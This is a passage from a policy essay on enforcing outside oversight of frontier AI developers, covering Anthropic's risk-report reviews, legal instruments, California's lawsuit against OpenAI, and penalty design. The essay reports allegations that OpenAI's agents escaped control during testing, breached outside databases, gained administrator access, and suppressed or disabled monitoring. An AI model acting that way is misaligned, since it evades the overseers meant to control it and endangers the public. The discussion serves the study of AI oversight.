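The October review covered a different part of the August report, on models that might act against their developer's intentions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarised the result as questioning Anthropic's method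 while affirming that the risk was low.

In November, METR's 11 weeks of access led to a sharper disagreement over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic set that threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

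The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. A reader of the public version would have thought the company was further from its threshold than its own staff did. An evaluator who sees both versions can catch such a difference in an afternoon, so every review should state whether the public version expresses as much uncertainty as the private one.

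METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, took the report and Anthropic's policy to mean that the company had already crossed the line, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

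The range is so wide that better arithmetic is unlikely to settle the matter soon, so the outcome depends on who gets the benefit of the doubt. Anthropic could remove most of the dispute by treating the threshold as crossed once an outside evaluator finds a crossing plausible. It would then sometimes introduce its safeguards a few months early, which seems a small drawback in exchange for an early warning.

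These reviews also depended on Anthropic's willingness to take part. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for the August one. If the trust requested a review every time, Anthropic's executives could not quietly skip it in a year when they expected bad news.

### What laws and agreements require

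A finding against a developer matters more if someone can act on it. The main public instruments differ in what they require, who can enforce them and how much a breach can cost.

| Instrument | Main duties | Who enforces it | From when | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, a board committee | Nobody | Signed September 2026 | None |
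| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents to the state | The state attorney general | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | The state attorney general | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the models | The European Commission | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
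| California's Unfair Competition Law | Avoid unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices | The attorney general and some local prosecutors, among others | Long in force | $2,500 per violation, in cases that officials bring |

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. Critics can still cite its specific promise of an outside evaluator. A company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord might also face a claim for deceiving its customers, although no one has tested such a claim.

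The American fines are tiny compared with what a leading developer could gain. If a two-week delay would cost a company $200 million, as in the earlier example, a $1 million fine would not make the company wait, even if the fine were certain. The fines could add up if a court found many violations, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework under SB 53.

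Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also rewards those that write vague ones. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring every framework to include specific terms, such as a named person who can halt a training run and a deadline for each test.

The EU can impose penalties on a more suitable scale. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion, which would outweigh a gain of €200 million if the chance of paying it was above about 13 percent. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Losing that market might cost a company more than the fine. But the Commission has held these powers for only a few months, so nobody knows how readily it will use them.

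Two California bills introduced in 2025 focused instead on the people doing the checking. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state, which would give the public somewhere to report misconduct. SB 813 originally proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers receive some protection from lawsuits, which would give companies a reason to invite scrutiny. But certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did when plants could choose them, while people harmed by a certified model would find it harder to sue.

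Congress could strengthen these penalties or remove them. In the autumn of 2026 a draft bill by Anthropic leaked. thezvi describes it as a variation on the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, stronger in some respects and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, another critic, objected that it would make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. As far as is known, Congress has passed neither bill. A developer deciding whether to invest in complying with state law has to consider that Congress may soon replace that law.

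### California's case against OpenAI

The lawsuit that California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI in November 2026 will test whether older laws can punish AI safety failures. Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. In his complaint, he alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

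Bonta alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some agents allegedly entered foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and others gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's critical systems, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. He argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). He also calls the company's public promises about safety and security deceptive.

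OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He cited the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misbehaviour, the Associated Press reported. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Pusateri's point about other laboratories has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations. It would matter if Bonta had to show that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it matters less to his claim that OpenAI misled the public, which depends on what OpenAI itself promised and did.

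The penalty could depend on how the court counts violations. At $2,500 each, 80 violations would cost OpenAI $200,000. If the court counted each person who relied on a misleading statement as a separate violation, a million people would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits, but it may be hard to work out how much it made from running its tests carelessly.

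A court order could be more valuable than money. If the judge ordered OpenAI to give evaluators specified access, or approved a settlement that required it, closing the accounts would be contempt of court. The promise would no longer be voluntary, and the evaluator couldn't waive it under pressure.

CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the complaint names both OpenAI's business and the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's safety committee is supposed to restrain the business, so the suit also puts pressure on an overseer. Directors who could be held responsible for the company's failures have more reason to ask awkward questions early. But they also have reason to avoid learning things that might later be used against them, unless the law treats deliberate ignorance as severely as knowledge.

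### Penalties the parties can arrange themselves

Developers and evaluators can write penalties into their own agreements without waiting for a court or a legislature, although few are known to have done so.

A deposit is the simplest way to make breach costly. If a breach would gain a developer $200 million and overseers would detect it half the time, the developer would need to place more than $400 million with a trustee for breach to lose money on average. The developer gets the money back if it keeps its word, so its cost is the return it gives up in the meantime. If the trustee earns 4 percent on government bonds and the developer could have earned 10 percent elsewhere, holding $400 million costs the developer $24 million a year. Construction firms routinely buy bonds that pay out if they fail to finish a job. No leading AI developer is known to have put up anything similar for its safety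 promises.

Ordinary contract damages are much weaker. A court usually awards the injured party what it lost, which for an evaluator might be a few months of salaries, even if the developer gained far more. The parties can't just write in a larger sum, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a damages clause that is really a punishment. A lawyer would need to design a large deposit carefully for the same reason. The evaluators' 2026 agreements are contracts, so some right to damages probably exists, but the published terms don't set an amount.

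Evaluators also need to face penalties for breach. An evaluator's employee who takes a developer's training method to a competitor might gain several million dollars, and the evaluator may not have enough money to compensate the developer. A heavy fine would bankrupt the evaluator without deterring the employee. Access logs and the threat of losing her professional accreditation would probably do more to stop her, because the logs make detection more likely and she would bear the loss of accreditation herself.

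Insurance works better against accidents than against deliberate breaches. Insurers usually refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, but an insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. American boiler insurers started doing this in the nineteenth century. If the insurer doesn't inspect, insurance can make matters worse by giving the developer less reason to be careful. A developer with a 20 percent chance of losing 50 has an expected loss of 10, but only 2 if an insurer covers four fifths of the loss.

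Insurers can already cover some uses of AI, but many are wary. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for those risks. They also want governments to make audits a condition of some purchases. A government can penalize a developer that doesn't meet these conditions by buying from someone else, without first winning a court case.

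Giving a third party control over access removes the gain from breaking a promise instead of adding a penalty. If a trustee holds a second key to the evaluators' accounts, the developer gains nothing by trying to shut them out early. Software companies have long used a similar arrangement, in which an agent holds the source code and releases it to customers if the supplier fails. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have given anyone a second key to evaluators' accounts. Third-party control may be the best of these devices for promises about access, because it works immediately and nobody has to estimate the developer's gain. It can't enforce a promise to stop training unless the trustee can also switch off the computers.

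### Examiners, inspectors and Boeing

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of resident bank examiners, but METR lacks the examiners' powers. It can publish, complain or leave, while American bank regulators can question a bank's officers under oath, fine the bank and remove its executives.

Even those powers don't guarantee that anyone will act in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. Supervisors were likely to detect problems, but the bank could reasonably expect few consequences.

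Nuclear inspection offers a closer model for access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and its rules entitle them to immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", which is very close to what Altman promised evaluators. The rules also forbid plant staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. An AI developer could already write both rules into a contract, but it would still lack a regulator that can shut it down, as the Commission can shut a plant.

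The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how hard it is to use that power. In 2001 the Commission's staff drafted an order to close the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, because similar reactors had developed cracks. The owner objected, and the staff let the plant run until February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the coolant. The Commission's inspector general concluded that the staff had agreed to the delay largely to spare the company expense. An AI safety committee would face the same pressure before a launch, with far less evidence about what usually goes wrong.

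The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved manufacturers' own employees, rather than outside inspectors, do much of the work of certifying aircraft on its behalf. These employees know the designs far better than the FAA's staff do, and the same advantage is the best argument for relying on an AI developer's internal safety team. But the manufacturer pays them and decides on their promotions. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did this work, 39 percent reported undue pressure.

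Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. A US House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the system in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the test but did not tell the agency. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA, and grounding the aircraft cost it far more.

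Such large losses should have deterred Boeing if its managers had expected them. They probably thought a crash unlikely, and the people under pressure to meet a deadline didn't expect to bear the losses themselves. Executives at AI developers could make the same mistake. Regular small penalties for skipped tests may therefore work better than a huge one after a disaster, because managers see them often enough to take them into account.

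Unlike the Boeing employee, embedded evaluators work for someone else, so the developer can't block their promotions. But they lack the nuclear inspector's legal right to stay. A law could give them much of the inspector's protection by making it an offence to shut out an accredited evaluator or lie to one, without giving the evaluator any power to run the company.

### Whether penalties discourage disclosure

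Heavy penalties can make a developer hide what it would otherwise reveal. Suppose an incident carries a penalty of 50 however the authorities learn of it, and they have a 20 percent chance of discovering it themselves. The developer faces a penalty of 50 if it reports the incident, but an expected penalty of only 10 if it keeps quiet. A developer that follows these incentives will say nothing, and other developers won't learn about a fault they may share.

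California's suit illustrates this worry, because Bonta uses OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. His office says OpenAI admitted to the 80 losses of control. A lawyer at another developer could fairly conclude that a candid report will end up in a complaint.

The usual reply is to punish concealment much more than the incident itself. If overseers detect 20 percent of hidden breaches, the law could set a penalty of 12 for a breach that the developer reports promptly and 65 for one that it hides. The expected penalty for hiding is then 13, so the developer does better by reporting. A deliberate breach worth 10 to the developer would be a net loss on average, whether reported or hidden. If overseers could detect half of all hidden breaches, the penalty for hiding one would only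 need to exceed 24.

An accidental breach brings the developer no gain, so there need be no penalty if the developer reports it promptly. American aviation has worked roughly like this since the 1970s. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes, aircraft accidents or deliberate violations.

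Developers would try to describe deliberate breaches as accidents, so someone independent would have to read the records before the company received the lower penalty. Even if the regulator reduces the penalty, customers may leave and investors may sue, and the public has a fair claim to compensation if an accident harms someone. The California Attorney General's Office wrote in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost" of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

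Under a schedule like this, OpenAI would have paid only a small penalty when it reported in October that its agents could disable monitoring, if it made that report promptly. If Bonta proves that OpenAI withheld the details of dozens of other incidents from his investigators, most of its penalty would be for withholding them.
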